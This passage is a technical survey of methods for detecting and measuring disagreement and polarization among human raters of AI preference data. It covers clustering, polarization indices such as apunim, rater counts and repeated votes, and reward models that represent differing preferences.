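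Even a cluster that passes this test may reflect a shared habit rather than shared preferences. Two careless raters who always click the first response will agree on every comparison if they see the responses in the same order. Showing each rater the responses in an independent random order prevents this.

Sparse data cause a more serious problem. If MultiPref's developers had assigned pairs at random, two raters would share only about four of them. Two raters who choose at random have a 1 in 16 chance of agreeing on all four, so more than 1,000 of the 17,766 combinations of two raters would agree completely by chance, and as many would disagree completely. Models that predict each rater's labels separately have a similar weakness. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* that a rater with few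 labels does not provide enough data to determine such a model, and that crowdsourced datasets have many such raters. Their alternative learns a numerical description of each rater while it learns to classify the texts. It predicted individual raters' views better, but no model can recover a preference that a rater's labels don't cover.

The developer also has to choose the number of groups, and one set of groups may not fit every kind of item. A rater could agree with one group about response length and with another about refusals, and clustering all the labels together would make both divisions harder to detect. Clustering each topic separately avoids this if the raters have labeled enough of the same items within each topic.

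Clusters are most useful when the developer can describe what divides them. *Mining Annotator Perspectives from Hate Speech Corpora* (Fell, Akhtar and Basile, 2021) looked for groups of raters with shared perspectives in English and Italian data, including data from raters whose backgrounds were unknown. Some of the groups were especially sensitive to xenophobia, islamophobia or homophobia. *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2020) trained a separate classifier for each automatically formed group. The combined classifiers identified more of the hate speech than a classifier trained on fully merged labels.

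### When raters rank several responses

Full rankings contain more information about each rater than single comparisons. The swap distance between two rankings measures how much they differ by counting the pairs of responses that appear in opposite orders. For example, the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A have a swap distance of 3.

Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, proposed three indices for rankings. They wrote about voters and candidates, but the same calculations work for $n$ raters who each rank $m$ responses. If $p_{ab}$ is the share of raters who put response $a$ above response $b$, the agreement index is the average margin over all pairs of responses:

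$$A = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{\{a,b\}}|p_{ab}-p_{ba}|.$$

Agreement is 1 when all rankings are identical. It is 0 when half of the raters reverse the other half's ranking, and also when every possible ranking is equally common, because in both cases raters split evenly on every pair of items.

The other two indices separate these cases by asking how well a few rankings can represent everyone. Choose $k$ rankings $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$, and count each rater's swap distance to the nearest of them. The smallest possible total is the k-Kemeny distance, named after a voting rule that picks the single ranking closest to all the votes:

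$$\kappa_k = \min_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k}\;\sum_{v}\;\min_{i}\;\text{swap}(v,\lambda_i).$$

Polarization is the improvement from using two rankings instead of one, and diversity is a weighted sum of the distances for every $k$:

$$P = \frac{2(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)}{n\binom{m}{2}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{n\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\kappa_k}{k}.$$

Suppose three of six raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other three rank them C, B, A. The total distance from the raters' rankings to the best single ranking is 9. With two rankings, each rater is compared to the nearer one, and the total falls to 0, so polarization is $2\times (9-0)/(6\times 3) = 1$. If each rater instead holds a different one of the six possible rankings, the total distance to the best single ranking is still 9. With two opposite rankings, four raters are one swap away from the nearer one, so $\kappa_2$ is 4 and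 polarization is $2\times (9-4)/(6\times 3) \approx 0.56$.

| Rankings of three responses | Agreement | Polarization | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two opposed halves | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All six equally common | 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

A score of 0.56 is high for a population with no camps. It arises because every ranking's reverse is also present, so two opposite rankings always represent people much better than one does. The effect shrinks as the list gets longer. When all rankings are equally common, Faliszewski and colleagues report a polarization of 0.232 with eight candidates, 0.13 with 20 and 0.024 with 500. Raters are more likely to rank four responses than 500, and the value for four is 0.39. A developer should compare the index with the value for equally common rankings of the same number of responses, rather than with 0.

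The number of raters also matters. With only two, each rater can be given their own ranking, so $\kappa_2$ is always 0. Even if they rank four responses at random, their polarization averages 0.5.

Computing these distances is hard in general, even for four raters when there are many responses. It is easy for four responses, because a computer can try all 276 ways to choose two of the 24 possible rankings. For longer lists, the developer can consider only rankings that some rater gave. The best choice among those gives a distance at most twice the smallest possible.

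Applied to one prompt, the polarization index shows whether the rankings form two groups, but not whether the same raters would be in those groups for the next prompt. The index could be extended by keeping each rater in one group for all prompts, finding the best ranking for each group on each prompt, and adding up the distances. The improvement from using two groups would then be large only if the same people opposed each other repeatedly. This extension requires each rater's complete rankings, whereas the agreement index needs only the vote shares for each pair, which could come from different raters.

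### Camps in yes-or-no votes

*Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, May 2026) extended the approach to elections in which voters approve or disapprove each candidate. Preference data can take this form if raters mark each response as acceptable or unacceptable, or if the developer treats each comparison as a candidate and a vote for response A as approval.

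Their polarization index works with any measure of agreement $a$. It divides the raters $V$ into the two groups that agree most internally, and subtracts the agreement among all raters:

$$\text{polarization} = \max_{V_1,V_2}\left(\frac{|V_1|}{|V|}a(V_1)+\frac{|V_2|}{|V|}a(V_2)\right)-a(V).$$

One version measures agreement by the average correlation between raters, including each rater's correlation of 1 with themselves. For the ten raters, this average is 0.16 in both versions of the dataset. With fixed dissenters, dividing the raters into the seven and the three raises it to 1, so polarization is 0.84. With changing dissenters, any division raises it to about 0.25, so polarization is about 0.09. This small rise is an artifact, because self-comparisons make up a larger share of the comparisons in a small group. In real data, searching for the best division would raise polarization a little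 more by fitting chance patterns.

The correlation version can fail on comparison data if the developer always calls the more popular response A. If the same three of ten raters always dissent, seven raters vote for A every time and three vote for B every time. Correlation is undefined for a rater whose votes never vary, and Faliszewski and colleagues set it to 1 in such cases, so the index would be 0 even though the two camps are perfectly opposed. Randomizing which response is called A solves the problem, as it did for alpha.

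Inconsistent voting lowers the index quickly. In a simulation with 60 voters and 60 candidates, two opposed parties of equal size scored 1. When the voters cast 60% of their votes at random, they still sided with their own party about 70% of the time, but the score fell to 0.17. Random votes alone scored 0.05. The index also measures division into exactly two groups, so three equal parties scored only 0.5 even though every voter always voted with their party.

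Faliszewski and colleagues found very low polarization in most of their real elections, including votes on comments on Pol.is, an online deliberation platform. Data from French presidential elections were relatively polarized. The simulation suggests that low scores like these can also come from camps whose members are inconsistent. Comparing the scores with those from shuffled data would help distinguish weak camps from no camps.

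### Testing groups chosen in advance

Sometimes a developer already has a suspicion about who disagrees, such as younger and older raters. Akhtar, Basile and Patti designed the P-index for this situation, in *A New Measure of Polarization in the Annotation of Hate Speech* (2019). It scores one item, and is high when raters agree within their groups but not overall. If $G_1,\dots,G_k$ are the groups, $G$ is everyone together and $a$ is agreement from 0 to 1, then

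$$P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{w=1}^{k}a(G_w)\,\bigl(1-a(G)\bigr).$$

Agreement measures how far the labels are from an even split. With two options, it is the square of the margin between their vote shares. A vote of 7 to 3 has a margin of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.16. If the seven constant allies form one group and the three constant dissenters form the other, each group has an agreement of 1, and the P-index is $1\times(1-0.16) = 0.84$.

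Meaningless groups also get a positive score. If the dissenters change at random and the developer splits the same raters into arbitrary groups of seven and three, the P-index still averages 0.24, mainly because three people often agree by chance. A developer should therefore compare the P-index with its average for random groups of the same sizes.

Akhtar and his co-authors tested the P-index on three hate speech datasets in English and Italian. They used it to reduce the influence of the most polarizing texts on a classifier, which improved its predictions. Doing the same with preference data could suppress sincere dissent, as HelpSteer2's filter can.

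### How apunim works

*Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) builds the comparison with random groups into its method, apunim. The method starts from nDFU, the score for a second peak in a histogram. An earlier version of the idea attributed an item's polarization to a set of groups if nDFU was above 0 for all the raters together and exactly 0 within every group. Real data almost never meet this condition, and the result is very noisy when there are few ratings per item.

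Pooling the ratings of many items would provide more data, but it can hide the disagreement. Suppose two groups each find a different one of two comments toxic. Each group then has one high and one low set of ratings, so their pooled histograms look the same. Apunim avoids this by scoring each item separately and then averaging:

1. Keep the items with an nDFU above a threshold, which was 0.2 in the main experiments, and with raters from at least two groups.
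2. Calculate the nDFU of one group's ratings for each item, and average over the items. This is the observed polarization, $P_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Divide the raters of each item at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones. Repeat this 100 times and average the nDFU of the random groups. This is the expected polarization, $P_{\text{exp}}$.
4. Calculate the score:

$$\text{apunim} = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}-P_{\text{exp}}}{1-P_{\text{exp}}}.$$

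A t-test then checks whether the score is unusual compared with the scores of random groups, with a correction for testing many groups.

A group that agrees internally has a low $P_{\text{obs}}$, which makes its score negative, but Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos interpret a positive score as a sign that a group agrees internally and disagrees with others. Their example is a misogynistic comment with an nDFU of 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. If random groups had an average nDFU of 0.6, the formula would give the women −1.25 and the men −0.58.

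The software's documentation contains the same conflict. apunim's *Module Documentation* describes a positive score as increased polarization due to group differences. But in the worked example in *Usage Examples*, one group rates two comments low and the other rates them high, and although the groups clearly differ, the printed scores are −1.35 and −1.78. Their sign matches the formula, but they fall outside the paper's stated range of −1 to 1. In what follows, a negative score therefore means that a group is more united than random groups, and a positive score means that it is more divided.

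### Results by ethnicity and gender

The team tested apunim on four datasets. They sampled 20,000 of the 106,035 comments in the Kumar dataset, where each comment has five toxicity ratings. The Sap dataset has 626 texts, each rated five or six times for hate speech. The other two datasets come from DICES, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The team used only its question about unfair bias.

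The paper's overview table swaps the two DICES datasets and lists the number of records as the number of comments. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report in *DICES Dataset* that DICES-350 has 350 conversations, each labelled by all 123 raters, which makes 43,050 records. DICES-990 has 990 conversations, each labelled by 60 to 70 raters from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. Aroyo and colleagues flagged 19 raters in DICES-350 for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast, and analysed the remaining 104.

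The table shows the statistically significant scores for ethnicity and gender.

| Dataset | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | African American −0.04, Asian 0.07 | None |
| DICES-990 | African American 0.09, Latino −0.13, White −0.12, Other 0.08 | Men 0.03, women −0.02 |
| Sap | Black −0.30, White 0.14 | Men 0.09, women −0.18 |
| Kumar | White −0.04 | Men 0.03, women −0.03 |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that ethnicity is the strongest and most consistent source of polarization. At least one ethnic group has a significant score in every dataset, but the direction varies. African American raters were more united than random groups in DICES-350 and more divided in DICES-990. White raters were more united in two datasets and more divided in a third. The differences are also often small. If random groups had an average nDFU of 0.5, a score of −0.30 would mean an nDFU of 0.35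 within the group, but a score of −0.04 would mean 0.48.

The results for gender are more consistent in direction. Women were more united than random groups in three datasets, and men were more divided. This suggests that women shared a view somewhat more often than a random group would, while men were spread across different views. Two opposed camps would produce a different pattern, with negative scores for both groups, as in the software's example.

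Two of the paper's other conclusions also depend on the sign, namely that very religious raters agree with each other and that less educated raters are more subjective. In the Kumar dataset, very religious raters scored 0.05 and those who did not consider religion important scored −0.08, so by the formula the less religious raters agreed with each other more. Raters who had attended college without getting a degree scored −0.03 and those with a bachelor's degree scored 0.04, so the less educated group also agreed more, contrary to the paper's conclusion. These scores come from five ratings per comment, far fewer than the roughly 20 that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos consider enough for stable estimates.

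### Polarization that no grouping explains

The paper also reports that most items have "inherent polarization", which no division of the raters can explain. An item counts as inherently polarized if its nDFU is above 0 for every subset of three or more raters.

The test can miss an obvious division among raters because it ignores groups with fewer than three members. If five raters give 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, grouping them by rating explains the disagreement perfectly, but each group has at most two members. Every subset of three or more has an nDFU of at least 0.5, because its ratings always have a gap between them.

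The result also depends on the number of raters. With seven or more ratings on a five-point scale, at least three must be equal or form an unbroken run such as 2, 3 and 4, so some subset always has an nDFU of 0. An item can therefore lose its inherent polarization because more people rate it. Five raters choosing at random, with each point on the scale equally likely, would produce inherent polarization only about 3% of the time, so finding it in most items is surprising. Recalculating the score for the same items with seven or more raters would show little, since it must then be 0. A better test would be whether the original raters divide in the same way on other items.

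### Demographic groups and hidden camps

Demographic groups are convenient because raters can report them in a short survey, but people of the same age or ethnicity can have very different preferences. Suppose 30 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men always prefer short responses, and everyone else always prefers long ones. A test by gender would correctly find a difference, since women favor short responses by 60% to 40% and men favor long ones by the same margin. But a developer who gave all women short responses would be wrong about 20 of the 50. Clustering the raters by their votes would exactly separate those who prefer short responses from those who prefer long ones, regardless of gender.

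Aroyo and colleagues describe demographic traits as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly, and note that their broad categories may hide differences within each group. In their results, the group that agrees most depends on the measure. Latine raters in DICES-350 had significantly higher agreement than other ethnic groups on a reliability measure, but White raters agreed the most when measured by entropy and by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The measures can conflict because reliability, like alpha, also depends on how much the items differ.

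The relevant division among raters may not be demographic. In DICES-350, a trust and safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority vote for 34% of conversations. In most of these, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd thought it was safe. Cultural background may explain some of the gap, but so could training and familiarity with the safety rules.

Still, clustering can miss a group that demographic information would reveal. A few raters from a targeted minority may recognize coded insults that everyone else overlooks. If the insults appear in only 2% of the items, these raters will agree with the majority on almost every item, and an algorithm that uses all the items will put them in the majority's group. A developer who knows which raters belong to the minority can compare their ratings of those items with everyone else's.

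The two approaches work well together when the developer keeps them separate at first. The developer can form clusters from half of the items and use the other half to test whether the same raters still oppose each other. The developer should compare the clusters with the raters' demographic traits only after this test. If a trait predicts a rater's cluster only slightly better than chance, the items that divide the clusters describe them better than the trait does. For example, "raters who prefer answers under 100 words" is a more accurate label than "younger raters" because it includes older raters who share the preference.

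## Collecting labels that can show the structure of disagreement

Clustering algorithms and polarization scores can only detect disagreement that the dataset contains. A minority view can be missing from the data because too few people labeled each item, or because the responses were too similar for raters to disagree about. Ordinary comparison data can't reveal some facts about raters, no matter how much a developer collects, so the developer has to plan for them before labeling starts.

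### How many raters an item needs

Suppose 20% of a population dissents on an item. Five randomly chosen raters will all side with the majority with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%, and the item will look unanimous. In another 6% of cases, at least three of the five will be dissenters, and the minority view will win the vote. With twenty raters, the chance that all of them side with the majority falls to about 1%.

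Detecting a smaller minority takes more raters per item. For a 95% chance of including at least one dissenter, an item needs 14 raters if 20% of people dissent, 29 if 10% do and 59 if 5% do. These are minimums, because a single dissenting vote could be a mistake.

Small samples also distort some of the measures. Entropy comes out too low on average, because a few raters rarely use every label that the population would use. To a first approximation,

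$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H] \approx H - \frac{K-1}{2m\ln 2},$$

where $\hat H$ is the entropy of $m$ raters' labels, $H$ is the entropy in the whole population, and $K$ is the number of different labels that the population uses. For Even spread, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.58 bits with five raters and 0.14 with twenty. It is rough for very small samples. The exact average for five raters is 1.61 bits, which is 0.71 below the true value of 2.32. For Opposed ends, where people use only two of the five ratings, the exact shortfall is 0.17.

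Entropy can therefore make one item look more divided than another just because more people rated it. Developers can avoid this problem by using pairwise disagreement multiplied by $m/(m-1)$, which is correct on average for two or more raters. This corrected measure is safer when some items have five labels and others have twenty.

The shape of a histogram is harder to estimate than its spread. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, another version of their paper on apunim, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) tested how many raters are needed for polarization estimates based on nDFU, the score for a second peak. For each number of raters, they drew 30 random samples and measured how much the estimates varied. The variation fell quickly at first, but adding raters beyond about twenty reduced it only slightly.

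Twenty raters per item is a reasonable target, but the evidence for it is thin. Only the two DICES datasets had many more than twenty, and most of their items show little polarization. Each added rater also tends to reduce sampling error by less than the one before, whatever the data. Going from 5 raters to 20 roughly halves the error, and halving it again takes 80, so how many raters are worthwhile depends on the budget. Twenty is also too few for studying a small group of raters. nDFU needs at least three ratings, and if a group makes up 10% of the pool, only about a third of items with twenty raters will have at least three from that group.

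### Who the raters are

Adding raters doesn't help if they are the wrong mix of people. Suppose 90% of a majority group and 10% of a minority group approve of a response. If the minority is 20% of the population but only 5% of the raters, the approval rates among raters and in the population are

$$0.95\times 0.9+0.05\times 0.1 = 86\%, \qquad 0.80\times 0.9+0.20\times 0.1 = 74\%.$$

This pool also understates disagreement. Two random raters disagree 24% of the time, compared with 38% for two random members of the population. Hiring a thousand more raters from the same source would make the pool's figures more precise but would not correct them.

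Pollsters correct for this by reweighting. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Here a minority rater counts as $0.20/0.05 = 4$ people and a majority rater as $0.80/0.95 = 0.84$, which brings approval back to 74%. A developer can weight a histogram of ratings in the same way and then calculate its variance or Esteban-Ray index.

Reweighting makes estimates less precise. In a pool of 100 raters, the minority's view would come from five people, and the corrected approval rate would be about as precise as one from 68 raters recruited in the right proportions. Reweighting also can't recover the minority's view on items that no minority member rated, which will be 36% of items if twenty raters from this pool label each one. Finally, it corrects only for traits that the developer recorded, and it assumes that minority members who do labeling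 work have the same views as those who don't.

Recruiting a balanced pool avoids most of these problems. Meta did this for Community Alignment, a preference dataset with 3,603 raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each country, the developers built a subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Together, these subsets include 2,215 raters. The developers reserve the term "representative" for a separate survey that they also matched on education and region.

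### Responses that are too similar

Raters can only disagree about the responses they see. Developers usually produce these by sampling one model several times, or by sampling several models that behave alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026), which introduced Community Alignment, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, religious and secular raters may choose the same one, and then no measure of disagreement will distinguish them.

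The team checked how common this is with a survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among responses to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, that differed along two dimensions researchers had derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing personal autonomy ("self-expression"). People's choices varied widely within every country. The team then had 21 language models answer the prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt, only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival one.

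The survey found dispersion but not polarization. In each country, participants' scores had a single peak near the balanced position. However, each score averages only a few choices, so weakly opposed camps could also have produced a single peak.

To fix this, the team asks one model for four responses at once and tells it that they should "represent diverse values". The team calls this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a second of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets containing a traditional response to 60% and the share containing a survival response to 53%. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably help.

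To test whether this matters for training, Zhang, Milli and colleagues built three datasets with the same prompts but different candidate responses. GPT-4o labeled each dataset by choosing the response that better fit a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the samples came from 21 models. Models fine-tuned on deliberately diverse responses from a single model did so about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the exact rates depend on how it applies each value. But it did the labeling and judging for all three datasets, so the difference in results must come from the responses.

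Diverse responses probably also make raters disagree more often than they would about a model's usual answers, so a developer should not use the rate of split votes in such data to predict how often users will disagree about a finished product. For comparison, Community Alignment includes a default response from Meta's Llama model in the first turn of each conversation, alongside three responses from the new method.

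### Asking each rater twice

A 50-50 vote can occur when every rater is indifferent or when raters are split into two firm camps. Asking each rater the same question twice can distinguish these cases, because indifferent raters repeat their first choice half the time, while firm raters repeat it every time.

The vote share and the repeat rate together also cover less extreme cases. If $p$ is one rater's chance of choosing A, $s$ is the average of $p$ over all raters, and $J$ is the share of raters who choose A both times, then $J$ is the average of $p^2$, and

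$$\text{Var}(p) = J - s^2.$$

| Population | Votes for A | Same choice twice | Variance of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 20% | 50% | 68% | 0.09 |
| Everyone chooses A 80% of the time | 80% | 68% | 0 |

The last two populations have the same repeat rate, which matches the 68% that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found. In one, the raters have opposite leanings, and in the other they all lean the same way. A developer needs both numbers to tell the two populations apart.

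The formula assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. Raters who remember what they chose will repeat it, so indifferent raters will appear to have firm preferences. The estimate is also noisy for a single pair. With twenty raters, a repeat rate of 68% has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a developer should pool the results from many similar pairs.

### What anonymous votes cannot identify

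*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that collecting more votes cannot, in general, replace collecting repeated votes from the same person. The paper assumes that users belong to different types, each with its own rewards, and that each user follows the Bradley-Terry model with their type's rewards. If nobody knows which votes came from the same person, the data contain only the share of votes for each response in each pair. These shares do not determine which response has the higher average reward across users.

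Their simplest proof starts from any population and changes it without changing the average:

1. Suppose every user's reward for A is 1 point higher than for B. A wins 73% of votes.
2. Add indifferent users until only one user in ten is from the original population, and multiply the original users' rewards by ten. The average difference is still 1 point, but A now wins only 55% of votes.
3. Repeat this with a factor of 100. The average difference is still 1 point, and A wins 50.5%. As the factor grows, the votes become almost indistinguishable from coin tosses.
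4. Start again from a population that prefers B by 1 point. Its votes approach the same coin tosses, so no method can promise to find the right order from a fixed number of votes.

The proof relies on a few users with enormous rewards, but moderate rewards cause the same problem. Suppose a fifth of users value A 4.6 points more than B, and the rest value B 0.5 points more than A. The first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second 38%, so the vote is 50 to 50, while A's average reward is 0.52 points higher. If we swap A and B throughout, the vote stays the same, but B's average is now 0.52 points higher. We could not distinguish the two populations even with unlimited anonymous votes on this pair. A reward model trained on such votes ranks responses by their Borda count rather than by average reward. A later section compares Borda count with other ways of combining preferences.

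The variance of rewards across users isn't identifiable either. Shirali and colleagues proved this for M-estimators, a broad class of methods that choose the estimate with the lowest total loss over the data. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is one example. With a large dataset, the total loss depends on the users only through the vote shares, so populations with equal shares get the same estimate. The indifferent users and the two firm camps produce identical anonymous votes even though only the camps vary in their rewards, which suggests that the problem goes beyond M-estimators.

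Two votes from the same person give an approximate answer. The variance of $p$ from the previous formula describes how much users' choices vary, and dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts it to rewards:

$$\text{Var}(\Delta r) \approx \frac{J-s^2}{\sigma'(\overline{\Delta r})^2}.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is a user's reward difference between the two responses, and $\overline{\Delta r}$ is its average. The approximation works best when users differ only a little. For two equal groups that choose A 80% and 20% of the time, it gives a variance of 1.44, while the true variance is 1.92. If the groups choose A 99% and 1% of the time, it gives 3.8, while the true variance is about 21. When the average difference is zero, the slope is 0.25 and the estimate cannot exceed 4. The method can therefore detect strong polarization but greatly understates it.

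If every type of user voted on the same pair, the unanimous votes alone would identify the average reward exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that all types choose A, divided by the chance that they all choose B, equals $e$ raised to the sum of their reward differences. In the example with a 50-50 vote, if each panel has one rater from the smaller group and four from the larger, unanimous votes for A are about 13 times as common as unanimous votes for B, which correctly shows that A has the higher average reward.

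Only 2% of these panels would be unanimous, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues proved that when there are more than three types of rater, no method of their kind that trains the policy directly on the votes, without a reward model, can avoid this waste. A developer who knows each rater's type can avoid it by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results.

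The gain from unanimous votes was modest in their test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous votes matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on unanimous votes raised the match rate to 93.9%.

### Gaussian reward models and their missing scale

Some reward models predict a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, which seems to solve the problem of representing disagreement. These Gaussian reward models assume that a response's value to a random rater follows a bell curve. The predicted chance that A wins is

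$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the fraction is 1.41 and A wins 92% of the time. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the fraction is again 1.41. As Fang and colleagues point out, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number never changes a prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the scale.

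Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the unknown scale could differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. A larger standard deviation for one prompt than for another would then not be evidence that the first prompt divides people more, which is often what a developer wants to know. If the whole model had one unknown scale, the problem would be minor, like not knowing whether a set of temperatures is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

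Fang and colleagues propose to fix the scale with two absolute questions about each response, which they call anchors. One asks whether the response is above a low threshold $\tau_1$, such as "acceptable", and the other whether it is above a high threshold $\tau_2$, such as "excellent". If the shares of people who answer yes are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

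Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people find a response acceptable and 50% find it excellent. Then $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 97.7% find it acceptable and 50% still find it excellent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 0.5.

Two anchors are enough only because the model assumes a bell curve, which has one peak. The formula fails when a response splits people into two distant camps. Suppose that 51% of people rate a response above 2 on a five-point scale and 49% rate it above 4. The anchors then imply a standard deviation of about 40 points, although the true value cannot exceed 2. Even with anchors, separating one rater's inconsistency from differences between raters requires repeated labels.

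In its experiments, the team derived the anchors from AI scores, not from people. It scored each response with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with a DeepSeek language model, and set the thresholds so that fixed shares of responses fell above and below them. The proof, however, requires anchors that reflect the same human judgments as the comparisons. A single score from an AI judge contains no information about how much people differ, so the learned standard deviation may partly measure how hard the judge's score is to predict.

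The results fit this concern. With MultiPref and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% for an ordinary Gaussian model to 80.4%. On PPE-P, the human preference benchmark, accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 58.2%, and a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels did better, at 59.3%. The anchored models also received extra supervision from a strong AI judge, which could explain much of the gain on RewardBench. The experiments show that cheap absolute labels can improve a reward model, but they don't yet show that the model has learned how much people disagree. A test with anchors from human raters would be more informative.

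### Choosing the best of three

Comparisons also don't show whether people who like one response tend to like another. In the earlier example with two opposed rankings (A, B, C and C, B, A), the votes on each pair are the same as they would be if all six rankings were equally common. But if raters choose the best of the three, the two opposed rankings give A and C half of the choices each and B none, while six equally common rankings give each response a third.

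*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It assumes that each person's rewards for all the responses follow a joint bell curve, with an average for each response and a correlation for each pair. With at least three responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations predict the same results for every pairwise comparison. If people also pick the best of three responses, only one combination fits their choices, apart from the arbitrary zero point and scale of the rewards.

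The proof first recovers full rankings. Someone who prefers B to C either likes B best of all or ranks A first, B second and C third, so

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = P(B \succ C) - P(B \text{ is best of the three}).$$

Only differences in reward affect choices, so each person's rewards for three responses can be drawn as a point on a plane. The six rankings divide the plane into six slices, and the share of people in each slice determines the center and shape of the bell curve. For more than three responses, the proof combines the results from overlapping sets of three. This works even with anonymous data because each answer contains information about several responses at once. However, the method assumes a bell curve, so it doesn't fit a population split into two sharply separated camps.

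On simulated data with strong correlations and no difference in average reward, a model trained on best-of-three choices was given a person's ranking of four items and correctly predicted their choice between two others 79% of the time. A model trained on pairs did no better than chance. The benefit was much smaller on real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, where some items were more popular than others. There, models trained on best-of-three choices usually matched the standard model without correlations or beat it by at most a point or two.

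Correlations can still matter when a developer wants to offer several styles of answer. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used their models to choose a two-item sushi menu. The standard model picked fatty tuna and regular tuna, which appeal to the same people. The model with correlations replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides people but appeals to many who care less for tuna.

Raters for Community Alignment chose the best of four responses, so their answers also contain information about correlations. A developer could easily lose this information by converting each choice into pairs of a winner and a loser, so it is better to store the whole choice. In the example with two opposed rankings, raters always choose A or C, so B would lose every pair it appeared in, even though half the raters prefer B to A and half prefer B to C.

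### How many repeats

Two answers from each rater show how much the probability of choosing A varies across raters, but not how those probabilities are distributed. Suppose half the raters in one population choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. In a second population, 18% always choose A, 18% always choose B, and 64% are indifferent, choosing each half the time. Both populations split 50 to 50 overall, and in both, raters repeat their first choice 68% of the time. A third answer from each rater doesn't distinguish the populations either. Only a fourth does, and only slightly, with 41% of raters in the first population and 44% in the second giving the same answer all four times.

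Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many times each user must repeat a comparison on each task to rank AI models by their average value to users. They let preferences differ in any way between users and tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and allow as many users as necessary. Whatever the method, the number of repetitions must grow in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two models with the closest averages.

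The obvious method does much worse. It estimates each user's preference from their repeated votes, limits the estimate to the possible range and averages over users. If a user's true preference is at the top of the range, errors can only lower the estimate. Averaging over more users does not remove this bias, so the number of repetitions has to grow at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$.

Better methods use the fact that a user's reward difference is, up to a constant factor,

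$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Since $p^k$ is the chance that the user chooses A $k$ times in a row, $d$ repetitions are enough to estimate the first $d$ terms. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows. If the largest possible difference in value gives the better model a 73% chance of winning, the paper's bound implies that 12 repetitions are enough for a gap of 0.1 and 18 for a gap of 0.01. The obvious method would need about a hundred times as many repetitions for a gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 0.1.

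One of the methods collects only one or two comparisons from most users and many from a few randomly chosen users, then gives the longer series more weight. In simulations it needed between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task on average. That is few enough to be practical, but some users still have to answer the same question a dozen times, and the theory assumes that their answers are independent. Existing datasets are far from meeting these requirements. LM Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous pairs of AI responses, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset, or fewer than three per user.

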